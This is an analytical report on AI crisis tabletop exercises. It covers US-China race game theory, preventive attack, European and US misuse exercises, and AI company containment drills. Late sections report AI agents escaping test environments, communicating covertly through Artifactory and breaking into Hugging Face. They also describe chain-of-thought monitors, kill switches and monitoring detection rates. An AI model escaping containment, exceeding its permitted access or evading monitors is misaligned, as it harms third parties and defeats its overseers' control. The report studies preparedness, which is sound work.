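An AI agent can also play the opponent. On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, brought together members of two House of Representatives committees for its exercise *Red Kraken*. A bipartisan group played the US government in a crisis set in summer 2027, and an AI agent played the Chinese government. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, and it adapted between moves.

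The politicians therefore had an opponent that could exploit their mistakes. But a record of documented operations contains only the occasions when China acted and someone noticed. It omits operations that officials in Beijing considered and rejected, so an agent trained on it may be too ready to attack.

The opponent's instructions can matter as much as its training. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), League and Dawson put two AI-played nuclear states, Red and Blue, into a border crisis. Earlier studies had led them to expect escalation, but the two states avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players had set their own aims in both games. For a third game, League and Dawson ordered Red to resolve the dispute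 on its own terms. If Red attacks under those orders, whoever wrote them helped cause the attack. The same applies to a human player who receives a card with the instruction that China must not lose the AI race.

### The race as a two-by-two game

Economists and strategists also study the race without human players, by assigning a value to each outcome and working out what a rational government would do. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk mitigation. Exactly one develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later.

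If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both incur a penalty, c, which represents dangers such as an uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

The following example uses invented numbers. Being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates. If only the United States accelerates, it has a 75 per cent chance of getting 10 and a 25 per cent chance of getting 2, so its average payoff is 8, minus an amount for the danger. Each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

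| | China careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Small danger (c = 1)** | | |
| US careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| US accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| **Large danger (c = 3)** | | |
| US careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| US accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

When the danger is small, the United States does better by accelerating, whatever China does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if China is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if China accelerates. China is in the same position, so both accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 6 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side will keep a promise to be careful, because each gains by breaking it.

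When the danger is large, a country whose rival is careful gets a payoff of 6 by being careful too and 5 by accelerating, so an agreement can hold. But if the rival accelerates, the country does better by accelerating too, because it gets 3 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The outcomes where both countries are careful and where both accelerate are stable, and each government has to guess which one the other expects.

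The model switches from one game to the other when c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 in this example. This is the amount a country gains in the race by accelerating while its rival does not. Whether the model produces a race or makes cooperation possible therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

In the coordination game with c at 3, a government does better by being careful only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will be careful too. With c at 5, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

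This also helps to explain the calls for acceleration in Two Moonshots. In the opening briefing, players learn that China has already decided on a crash programme, so the chance that it will be careful is close to zero from the start. In the model, the best response is then to accelerate, however large the danger, because one reckless country is enough to expose both to all of it.

That last step assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues suggest changing in future work. Suppose instead that the danger lowers each country's payoff by 3 if one country accelerates and by 6 if both do. Two racing countries now get 0 each, while a country that stays careful against a racing rival gets 1. Being careful is then better whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears. The players who wanted an understanding with Beijing despite its moonshot may have reasoned this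 way, or may have believed that China could still be talked out of it.

Other models of the same two countries reach different conclusions. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a game in which cooperation produces the most economic growth but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding the chance of a pre-emptive strike or "wonder weapons" that come with AGI makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes accumulating dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

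### How close AGI seems

Two rivals that meet repeatedly can punish each other for cheating, which often makes cooperation easier. This reasoning is harder to apply to the AI race because AGI arrives only once and ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the countries choose their pace in every round, with some chance each time that AGI arrives. Until it does, both earn a return from ordinary progress in AI.

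In the small-danger version above, a single game leads to a race, but repeated play can sustain an agreement to be careful. In an example with invented numbers, each country scores 1 per round while both are careful and 0.5 while both race, and a country racing alone scores 1.5. They agree to be careful, and if either cheats, both race from then on. The agreement holds if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 50 per cent, and collapses if it is higher. When AGI is far off, a country that cheats gives up many rounds of higher scores. If AGI will probably arrive this round, that country may win before the other can punish it.

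Two Moonshots gives China a 12-month deadline, which puts its players near the bad end of this range. The same people might find diplomacy more attractive if the deadline in the intelligence report were ten years. In Root's model, however, repetition makes competition worse, so even two RAND papers differ on whether a longer race would be calmer.

Exercises with people can test some of the assumptions in these models. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments agree on the size of the prize, the danger and the odds. In Two Moonshots, advisers to a single government could not agree on them. Their argument over a lasting first-mover advantage concerned A minus B, and their argument over safety concerned c. Players also proposed moves that are not in the model, such as sharing classified data with a company. The exercise cannot reveal the true values, but it shows that a policy that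 works only if everyone shares one estimate is unlikely to hold up once advisers discuss it.

An exercise with a real Chinese side could also reveal that China is racing only because the United States is. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may care more about building frontier models, and China more about spreading their use. Suppose that being first is worth only 5 to China and that the danger is still small. China would now prefer to be careful if the United States were careful. But the United States still gains by accelerating, and once it does, China's best response is to accelerate too, because that gives it 2.5 instead of 1.75. The Americans would see China racing for AGI and might conclude that it had always meant to. Players who know China only through an intelligence briefing have little chance of discovering this mistake, but a well-informed person playing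 China could point it out.

### Breakwater and preventive attack

RAND's Breakwater, from April 2026, examines the most drastic move in a US-China AI race. The game includes players' beliefs about the arrival of AGI, and its results so far are preliminary.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that could lead a state to go to war over AGI, whether to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI quotes RAND's finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first.

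With the numbers from the two-by-two game, a country whose rival is pulling ahead has a 25 per cent chance of being first, which is worth 4 before counting any shared danger. An attack that made the race even again would raise this to 6, so it would be worthwhile if the war harmed the attacker by less than 2. If the leaders instead believe that being first is worth 50, the same attack gains them 12, and they might accept a much worse war even though their rival has done nothing different. If the leaders think they have many years to catch up, their odds are already closer to even and an attack gains them little.

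The calculation assumes that leaders know their rival is ahead and that an attack would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that threats of preventive attack are credible, because intelligence is unreliable and there is no clear threshold for when to strike. He proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Kreps, in Perry World House and RAND's collection of commissioned papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), sees the danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI. Uncertainty may make a government hesitate, or it may persuade a government to act before it can be sure.

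A game about preventive attack can easily lose this ambiguity. If players are told in a briefing that the rival is six months from AGI, the organisers have supplied the threshold that Mazarr thinks is missing, and players who attack are responding to a certainty that no real leader would have. Two Moonshots keeps more of the ambiguity in its second turn, when players have only a company's claim that it has reached AGI.

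How much Breakwater can show about escalation also depends on who plays China. An American expert in that role can surprise the other players and punish a careless threat, but will still be acting on an American idea of Beijing, as the mostly Western players did in Intelligence Rising. If the exercise is run only a few times, one unusually bold player could also make an event look like a trigger for war. Organisers could check for this by having several people play China in the same crisis and seeing whether they attack at the same point.

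In August 2026, CNAS recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The opposite case needs rehearsing too. In the second turn of Two Moonshots, an American company may already have AGI, and China's government might consider a preventive attack. Six groups of American advisers could discuss what Beijing might do, but none of them had to decide whether to attack.

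Exercises may also affect the risk they study. Import AI sees a dilemma in the RAND research, because teaching policymakers how powerful AI could become may also give them the beliefs that make an attack more likely. A two-hour exercise in which AGI is imminent and decisive could have this effect on its players. Organisers could test this by asking players, before and after the exercise, how soon they expect AGI, how long they think a lead would last and whether they would support a strike to prevent such a lead.

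## Exercises on criminal and accidental misuse of AI models

In RAND's FlowGPT exercises in Europe, players respond as a government when criminals misuse an AI model that it helped to fund. In its Viral Uplift exercises in the United States, they respond when a virus that someone generated with AI escapes by accident. A government has fewer options in these cases than against a rival state, which it can threaten or bargain with.

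### A model that the state had paid for

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran the FlowGPT exercise once each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each session used the two-turn Day After format, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

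Every player was a senior official, whereas two-thirds of the players in Robot Insurgency were analysts. The findings are therefore better evidence than Robot Insurgency's of how officials reason about an AI crisis. But each country had only one session, so any difference between the German and French groups could be due to the particular people who took part.

FlowGPT is a fictional model, one of the most capable of its time. In the first turn, criminals are using it for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government has publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model with equivalent abilities and few safety constraints.

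### What the second turn took away

When a company runs a model on its own computers, every user has to go through the company, so it can close accounts, check who its customers are, refuse more kinds of request, hand its logs to the police or switch the model off. A minister can ask for any of these measures, and can press harder if the government funds the company.

Even the most drastic measure is realistic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to them for everyone.

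Criminals can run their own copy of an open-weight model, which leaves the company with no accounts to close and no logs to read. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, points out that users can also get around the built-in safeguards by training the model further or wording their requests cleverly.

The competitor also weakens the measures that still work on FlowGPT. Suppose the ministers restricted FlowGPT to verified customers in the first turn. The criminals now have a substitute that is just as good, and so do honest customers who find the checks annoying. The government still suffers politically for restricting its own company but gains much less security. The police may even be worse off, because they could see what some of the criminals were doing from FlowGPT's logs.

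Open-weight models do make testing easier, because a government can download one and test it without the developer's permission. A hospital's security staff can also use one to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Both tasks require skilled staff, whom the officials said they lacked.

Events in June 2026 roughly followed the same order. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that within about two weeks of Anthropic's shutdown, a Chinese developer released GLM-5.2, an open model that could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. Opus 4.8 was not one of the two models Anthropic had withdrawn, so GLM-5.2 was a less complete substitute than the one in the exercise.

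Most European ministers would start in a position closer to the scenario's second turn than its first. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that Europe has limited leverage in the AI supply chain, and in *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) want the EU to depend less on American frontier models. If criminals were using an American model, a Dutch minister would have no funding to withdraw from its developer. The scenario gave the players more power over the developer than they would probably have in reality, and a conflict of interest they might not have.

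### Deciding whether it was a crisis

The officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis instead of responding to them. Criminals attack companies every day, so a wave of AI-assisted attacks at first looks like a rise in ordinary crime. The classification also affects who is in charge, because the police and the cyber agency normally handle a rise in crime and the cabinet handles a national crisis. The officials wanted escalation thresholds that everyone had agreed on beforehand.

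Such a threshold is hard to set. Suppose a country averages 40 serious cyberattacks a month and the attacks are independent of each other. If the cabinet meets in any month with 50 or more, it will meet about once every 14 months by chance alone. A threshold of 60 would almost never cause a false alarm, but if AI raised the average by 30 per cent, to 52, most months would still fall below the threshold. A government that wants to catch a rise early has to accept some unnecessary meetings.

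A count of attacks also can't show whether FlowGPT caused the increase. Finding out requires combining the government's information about victims with the developer's information about users. In the exercise, officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's voluntary assessment, which might be biased. Even an honest developer could be wrong, since its logs don't show what customers did with the model's answers.

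The officials therefore wanted independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks. This is a sensible request, though one of the organisers, the UK AI Security Institute, does this work itself.

### Acting against a national champion

Restricting FlowGPT would have meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee a company it had promoted. It would also have damaged a strategic asset, causing political and economic harm. Officials in all three countries noticed this dilemma and took it seriously. However, the exercise can't show how common it would be, because the organisers created it by making the state the developer's backer.

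The Anthropic shutdown suggests that acting firmly in one crisis could also leave a government with less information in the next. The lesson for American developers, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026), is that the government can suspend their flagship products with little warning. Axios thought companies might become wary of showing off their most capable models. This is a serious drawback for a government that already depends on what developers choose to share.

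Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement to obtain more information from developers. A reporting duty is much easier to negotiate in a funding contract, while the company still wants the money, than once criminals are using its model and its lawyers have told staff not to disclose anything.

### Whom to warn

The officials found it more useful to give the most exposed organisations specific, practical information than to issue a broad warning or say nothing. For example, if a government tells hospitals which remote-access software criminals are breaking into, they can fix it the same day, whereas an announcement that AI-enabled attacks are increasing gives them nothing to act on.

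National agencies had no baseline assessment of how vulnerable infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the players couldn't decide what to protect first. Their proposals included restricting access to the model and staging simulated attacks on critical systems. Of these two, only the simulated attacks would still help much after the open-weight model appeared.

Players also debated whether to share threat intelligence with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly with potential adversaries. American players in Cyber Surprise had a related problem, because a warning could reveal to Beijing what they knew. The case for sharing widely with countries such as China and Russia is stronger when the attackers are criminals, who could attack hospitals and banks there too. However, some states tolerate criminal groups that attack only foreigners, and a warning to those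 states might reach the attackers.

According to the report, international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and governments need agreements they can activate quickly. All the players belonged to the same cabinet, so this view presumably comes from their experience as officials.

### A virus that nobody meant to release

Viral Uplift uses the same imaginary committee of senior US officials as Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues ran the exercise ten times with 119 officials, analysts and subject experts.

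The players' views on whether to restrict access to AI models depended on whether they considered AI a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. Roughly, a force multiplier makes dangerous groups more effective, while a game changer alters the nature of the threat, for example by making many more groups dangerous.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 50 groups have the skills to attempt an attack and each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding over some period. On average, there will be one successful attack. If AI doubles each group's chance, the average rises to two. If intelligence agencies then stop half the groups, it returns to one.

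Now suppose that AI does nothing for the skilled groups but gives 5,000 unskilled ones a 0.1 per cent chance each, so that the average is six attacks. Stopping half the skilled groups would reduce the average only to 5.5, but restrictions on the models that halved the unskilled groups' chances would reduce it to 3.5. It therefore makes sense to restrict the models in this case, rather than concentrate on particular groups as in the first.

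Restrictions also affect legitimate users. Players saw a tension between security and scientific and commercial progress. This tension must be especially awkward during a pandemic, when researchers may want the same kinds of tools to develop treatments. FP Analytics (2024), the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, ran an earlier simulation about an AI-engineered pathogen, and one of its main recommendations was to use AI's life-saving applications.

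According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a later RAND report sets out nine strategies, rather than a single approach, against a range of actors who might use AI to make a biological weapon.

### Attribution after an accident

In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to know who had attacked them. The release in Viral Uplift was an accident, so finding its source would not identify an enemy in the same way. It was more urgent to learn who else was close to having such a weapon and to decide what would justify acting against them. Players disagreed about the thresholds for escalation and deterrence, and wanted better monitoring of proliferation and more intelligence and counterintelligence.

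Deterrence works less well against accidents. A threat of retaliation may stop a government from using a weapon, and might make it more careful with one, but it can't stop a technician from making a mistake. It also gives whoever made the mistake a reason to hide it, which would leave other countries less time to respond. A state that attacked deliberately could also claim it was an accident.

### Early warning as the first priority

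The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A few days matter a great deal at the start of an epidemic. If infections double every five days, a government warned 15 days sooner starts with an eighth as many cases. Early warning is also useful whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer, and whether the release was deliberate or accidental, so players could agree on it even if they disagreed about those questions.

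For the same reason, the result provides little information about AI. People who had lived through COVID-19 would probably have asked for better early warning even after an exercise about a natural virus. Surveillance also does not prevent a release.

However, AI could create a new problem for biological surveillance systems. In *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), a workshop asked experts to imagine how someone might misuse a particular set of AI tools designed for biological surveillance. They found the tools of little use for designing harmful biological agents, and using them made the imagined plans more complicated than the alternatives. The experts were more worried that an attacker could corrupt the data or hack the system to produce false alarms, to distract from a real attack or make people stop trusting the warnings.

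The workshop looked at one narrowly defined set of capabilities, so it does not show that AI can't help anyone make a biological weapon. But its participants could conclude that the AI was of little use to an attacker. Viral Uplift ruled out that conclusion by starting with an AI-generated virus already spreading. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, made a similar choice for its exercise at the 2025 Munich Security Conference, which showed senior leaders the devastating results of misusing AI in biology.

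### What a government could still recall

In the first turn of FlowGPT, restricting the model could have stopped some of the attacks under way. In the second turn, the model could no longer be recalled, but governments could still repair the systems that criminals were attacking. In Viral Uplift, the virus itself could not be recalled, so restricting AI models might prevent the next virus but would not help people who were already ill.

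The two sets of players also had different powers. The European officials governed a country with one national developer, while the American players advised a president whose government has authority over several of the world's leading AI companies. The Anthropic case shows how far a US order can reach, but that authority would not extend to a laboratory abroad running an open-weight model.

Many of the difficulties in both exercises would also come up without AI. The table separates the older part of each problem from what AI adds.

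| Problem | What is familiar from other crises | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding when attacks amount to a national crisis | Governments face this with any wave of cyberattacks | One model may be behind many attacks that look unrelated |
| Knowing which infrastructure to protect first | Agencies need this for any cyberattack | Attackers may find weaknesses faster than agencies can list them |
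| Judging how dangerous the product is | Regulators often rely on a manufacturer's data | Even the developer may not know everything its model can do |
| Stopping the spread of a dangerous tool | Nobody can recall leaked hacking software | A model can look for new weaknesses after defenders fix the old ones |
| Detecting an outbreak early | Any epidemic requires this | Attackers may corrupt AI-based warning systems |
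| Finding out who else wants the weapon | Intelligence agencies already do this for other weapons | More groups may be capable of trying |

The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals using a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, helps explain the fourth row. Nobody could recall the tool, but Microsoft had already issued an update that closed the weakness it exploited, so updated computers were safe from it. No single update would defeat an open-weight model that can find weaknesses by itself.

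Poor coordination is another old problem. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes a NATO exercise in which ministries worked alongside each other rather than together and didn't always align their public messages. Remote players had trouble synchronising their responses across time zones.

Europe already runs cyber crisis exercises on a much larger scale than the FlowGPT sessions. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* describes a two-day exercise in June in which more than 5,000 people rehearsed responses to attacks on ports and railways. Adding an uncooperative AI developer to an exercise of that size would be a cheap way to find out which problems don't arise in ordinary cyber crises.

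### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a one-day exercise in Ottawa with a very different format. They invited about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, to discuss what the world might look like in 2030 and what governments should do about it now. Nobody played a minister or had to respond to a crisis by a deadline.

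Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how the organisers chose the scenarios. They combined five possible rates of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI and three patterns of competition between developers, which gives 30 combinations. They then selected five, favouring extreme ones that they thought governments neglected:

- AI progress stalls, but people adopt existing systems widely.
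- AI approaches human-level ability and remains mostly controllable.
- Several companies or states each control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.
- One company or state controls the only superintelligence.
- A superintelligence escapes human control.

Misuse was a concern even in the stall, the mildest scenario. Participants expected widely available AI to give lone actors and small groups abilities that used to require expertise. They also thought job losses could cause unrest and make these abilities more dangerous. A player in the FlowGPT exercise would have had little reason to bring up unemployment, because criminals were already attacking and the cabinet had to respond.

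The format also allowed an unplanned comparison between a world in which the United States controls the only superintelligence and one in which China does. In the American scenario, participants debated the possible benefits but also feared nuclear war, a military coup and extreme concentrations of wealth. In the Chinese scenario, they identified no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. The technology was the same in both, so the contrast mostly reflects what participants thought of the two countries. When someone said the United States might not remain an ally, some suggested that Canada should hope to be on good terms with it.

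Participants in a day like this can connect problems that a crisis exercise keeps apart, but they don't have to choose between them. The report divides policies into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. It then says that governments may need to pursue both as soon as possible, so a minister with a limited budget would still not know where to start.

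*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes a related criticism of the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it says explores possible worlds instead of what a government must be able to do. The Ottawa participants came closest to discussing the latter in the closing session, when one asked which objective measures and milestones to watch and what to do when AI reached them. The FlowGPT officials wanted much the same thing after a simulated crisis.

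One participant in the Ottawa discussion observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest people or organizations controlled superintelligence. In FlowGPT, the officials lost control because a powerful model suddenly became available to everyone. If a government responds by allowing only a few trusted companies to build such models, it reduces the danger from criminals but gives those companies more of the power that worried people in Ottawa.

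## Exercises inside AI companies and with industry

In Robot Insurgency and FlowGPT, officials repeatedly needed things that only AI companies could provide, such as logs, engineers or a decision to switch a model off. In many of these crises, a company would also be the first to respond. But the public knows far less about how AI companies rehearse for crises than about how governments do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to drills or exercises at some point, but neither is known to have published an after-action report on one.

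### Preparing for a backlash

The most detailed account is a 9 October article by the journalist Curi (2026), *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. She reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what the public and politicians might do after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a large cyberattack that cut people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told her they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

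The planners assumed that the Democrats would gain ground in the November midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down. They also saw three obstacles: an ageing Congress might not understand AI well enough to act, a slowdown could damage an economy that now relies heavily on building AI infrastructure, and people had already downloaded many open-weight models. Each point is plausible, but together they suggest that a shutdown would fail or do harm. Planners who start with that view are unlikely to spend much time on how their own company would carry one out.

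Curi describes the planning as mainly a race to educate members of Congress. The executives don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Congress has good reason to learn about AI early, since the officials in RAND's exercises wished they had understood the technology before the crisis. But the company responsible for a disaster may also have taught Congress how to respond to one. Congress also may not be the first to act. The Anthropic shutdown in June 2026 followed export controls from the Commerce Department, not a new law.

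It is hard to tell how much of this planning involves exercises. Curi doesn't mention roles, turns or a facilitator, and "gaming out" a scenario may just mean holding a meeting about it. OpenAI told her that its teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises", which sound like tabletop exercises, and that the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". It did not say whether any of them involved a public revolt. Anthropic declined to comment.

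OpenAI and Anthropic have already faced a mild version of the political reaction. In July 2026, both disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. House Democrats then questioned them about it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*.

Sean Lawson has criticised "day after" planning in general. A more specific problem here is that a company could answer every question from Congress well and still be unable to stop its own AI.

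### What a containment drill would test

A containment drill would start with an alert that might be false. Someone has to notice the alert, decide whether it is real and stop the right processes, and any of these steps can fail even if the others work.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. If staff don't identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, they must pause the activity.

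Stopping the AI should take much less time. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's precautions from training to release. According to a Japanese news report on them, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model's output must end within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop a research run. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically.

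The 30-minute rule is sensible because it makes staff who are still unsure pause the activity. But they can easily avoid that disruption by calling the alert a false alarm. If 99 of every 100 alerts are false, an engineer who dismisses them all will be right 99 per cent of the time but will miss the real one.

A company could test for this by planting realistic alerts without telling the staff on duty, including at three in the morning. It would need many alerts, because staff who responded correctly to 20 in a row might still miss as many as 14 per cent of similar alerts in the long run. They might also do worse with a real incident that looked nothing like the planted alerts.

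A drill would also show how much staff choose to switch off. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account. An engineer who halts one agent may leave colluding agents running, while one who halts the whole account may bring down a hospital's booking system. Players in Robot Insurgency faced the same choice on a larger scale, and a company can rehearse it with the people who would make it in a real incident.

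All of this assumes that monitoring raises an alert. According to its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks in every trial, 12 in some trials and 20 in none. The average detection rate in a single trial was therefore between 23 and 47 per cent, depending on how often it caught those 12. Axios quotes a higher figure, 50 per cent of malicious behaviour, which appears to count any attack caught at least once.

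The research nonprofit METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched. Both tests provide useful evidence about the monitoring software, but neither measured what Anthropic's staff would do after an alert.

### What happened to OpenAI's safety drills

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks from AI. It made the company's Preparedness team responsible for safety drills (OpenAI, 2023). *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, quotes the promise of "regular safety drills to stress-test against the pressures of our business".

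The purpose was good, because a company may know how to stop a model and still hesitate when a product launch is near. A drill that included a sales director pushing for the launch would test that hesitation better than a drill about servers.

OpenAI dropped this promise in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), where the tenth item in the list of changes at the back is to "deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI says it is turning to "a more durable approach" of continuously testing its safeguards, including through red-teaming, in which people or AI systems attack the safeguards to find weaknesses.

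| Date of policy | Safety drills | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | The Preparedness team manages them | An internal advisory group maintains a fast-track process |
| April 2025 | Lower priority than continuous testing of safeguards | The fast track remains, and security staff are on call around the clock |
| May 2026 | The section on incidents does not mention them | A response plan covers detection, severity, containment and reporting |

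The change has some merit. Automated red-teaming can run against every new version of a model, whereas a company learns little from a drill in March about a model it trains in September. But red-teaming mostly shows whether a safeguard holds. A company learns from a drill what people do when the safeguard has failed, and it needs to know this most when its red-teaming has missed something.

The May 2026 document in the table is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It refers to a playbook called the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how to decide whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then investigate and contain the incident. Afterwards the company "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", so a review is optional even for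 a real incident.

A drill could also test who has the authority to stop a model. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* had argued that each of the four groups involved in these decisions should have a "big red button" to halt everything in an emergency. It compared the problem with the Challenger space shuttle disaster, when engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it. A rehearsal in which the chief executive could not be reached would show whether OpenAI's staff knew who could act instead.

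The 2025 version was still in force when OpenAI faced a real emergency. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was coming, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the old one on 1 September. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

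The "preparedness exercises" that OpenAI mentioned to Curi in October may be these drills, which the company could have continued at a lower priority or resumed after July. OpenAI's policy staff might instead run something quite different.

Anthropic's commitment is more specific. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) notes that the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes "incident readiness exercises". The October 2024 version of the policy lists the kinds of incident they would cover, including stolen model weights, severe flaws in a released model and a pause in training. As described, these exercises are about containment. The commitment does not show how often Anthropic has held them or how they went.

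### The July incident as a test

The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence about containment than any of these commitments. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in an internal test environment began using Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages, to communicate with one another in May 2026. In early July, agents compromised the tool and caused an outage. They then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face.

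Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The company had published the framework describing its response plan only about two months before the break-in. The plan could not help until someone recognised the outage as an AI safety incident rather than a fault in a software tool. An ordinary tabletop exercise would have skipped that problem, because the facilitator would have opened by announcing that AI agents had escaped.

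OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which would have been ample time under the 30-minute rule. But OpenAI designed the system after it knew what the agents had done, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different attack. Constantin estimates that the monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing, and that expense gives managers a reason to reduce it once memories of July fade.

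In the technical report, the company also promises to centralise and strengthen its incident response, which suggests that responsibility had been spread across several teams. In November, OpenAI announced a "security sprint", in which researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. This should make another escape less likely, but the company would need a different exercise to test its reorganised response, preferably one that begins with a routine outage and leaves staff to work out that an AI caused it.

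### CISA's exercises with AI companies

In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought companies and officials together to rehearse responding to cybersecurity incidents involving AI. It held the first exercise in June at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI specialists from government and industry, including people from Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, spent four hours on a simulated incident in an AI-enabled system. CISA held a second exercise, on an incident in the financial sector, in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models.

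In January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which drew on both exercises. It sets out what companies should report when they discover an attack or a vulnerability in an AI system, and what CISA will do with the information. For example, a company that finds someone tampering with its model can use a checklist to describe the attack in a form that other companies can act on. The playbook is voluntary and does not cover how to stop an AI.

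CISA had announced before the exercises were over that they would inform a playbook, so they aren't independent evidence that the industry needed one. They could still help CISA find out what the companies were willing to share. A company is generally willing to report an attack by a foreign hacker, but it may be less willing to report that its own model attacked someone else, as happened in July 2026, because the company itself may be at fault.

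The playbook relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies some legal protection when they share information about threats. The law lapsed at the start of October 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily in November. Lawyers who don't know whether the protection will last have good reason to advise companies against sharing information.

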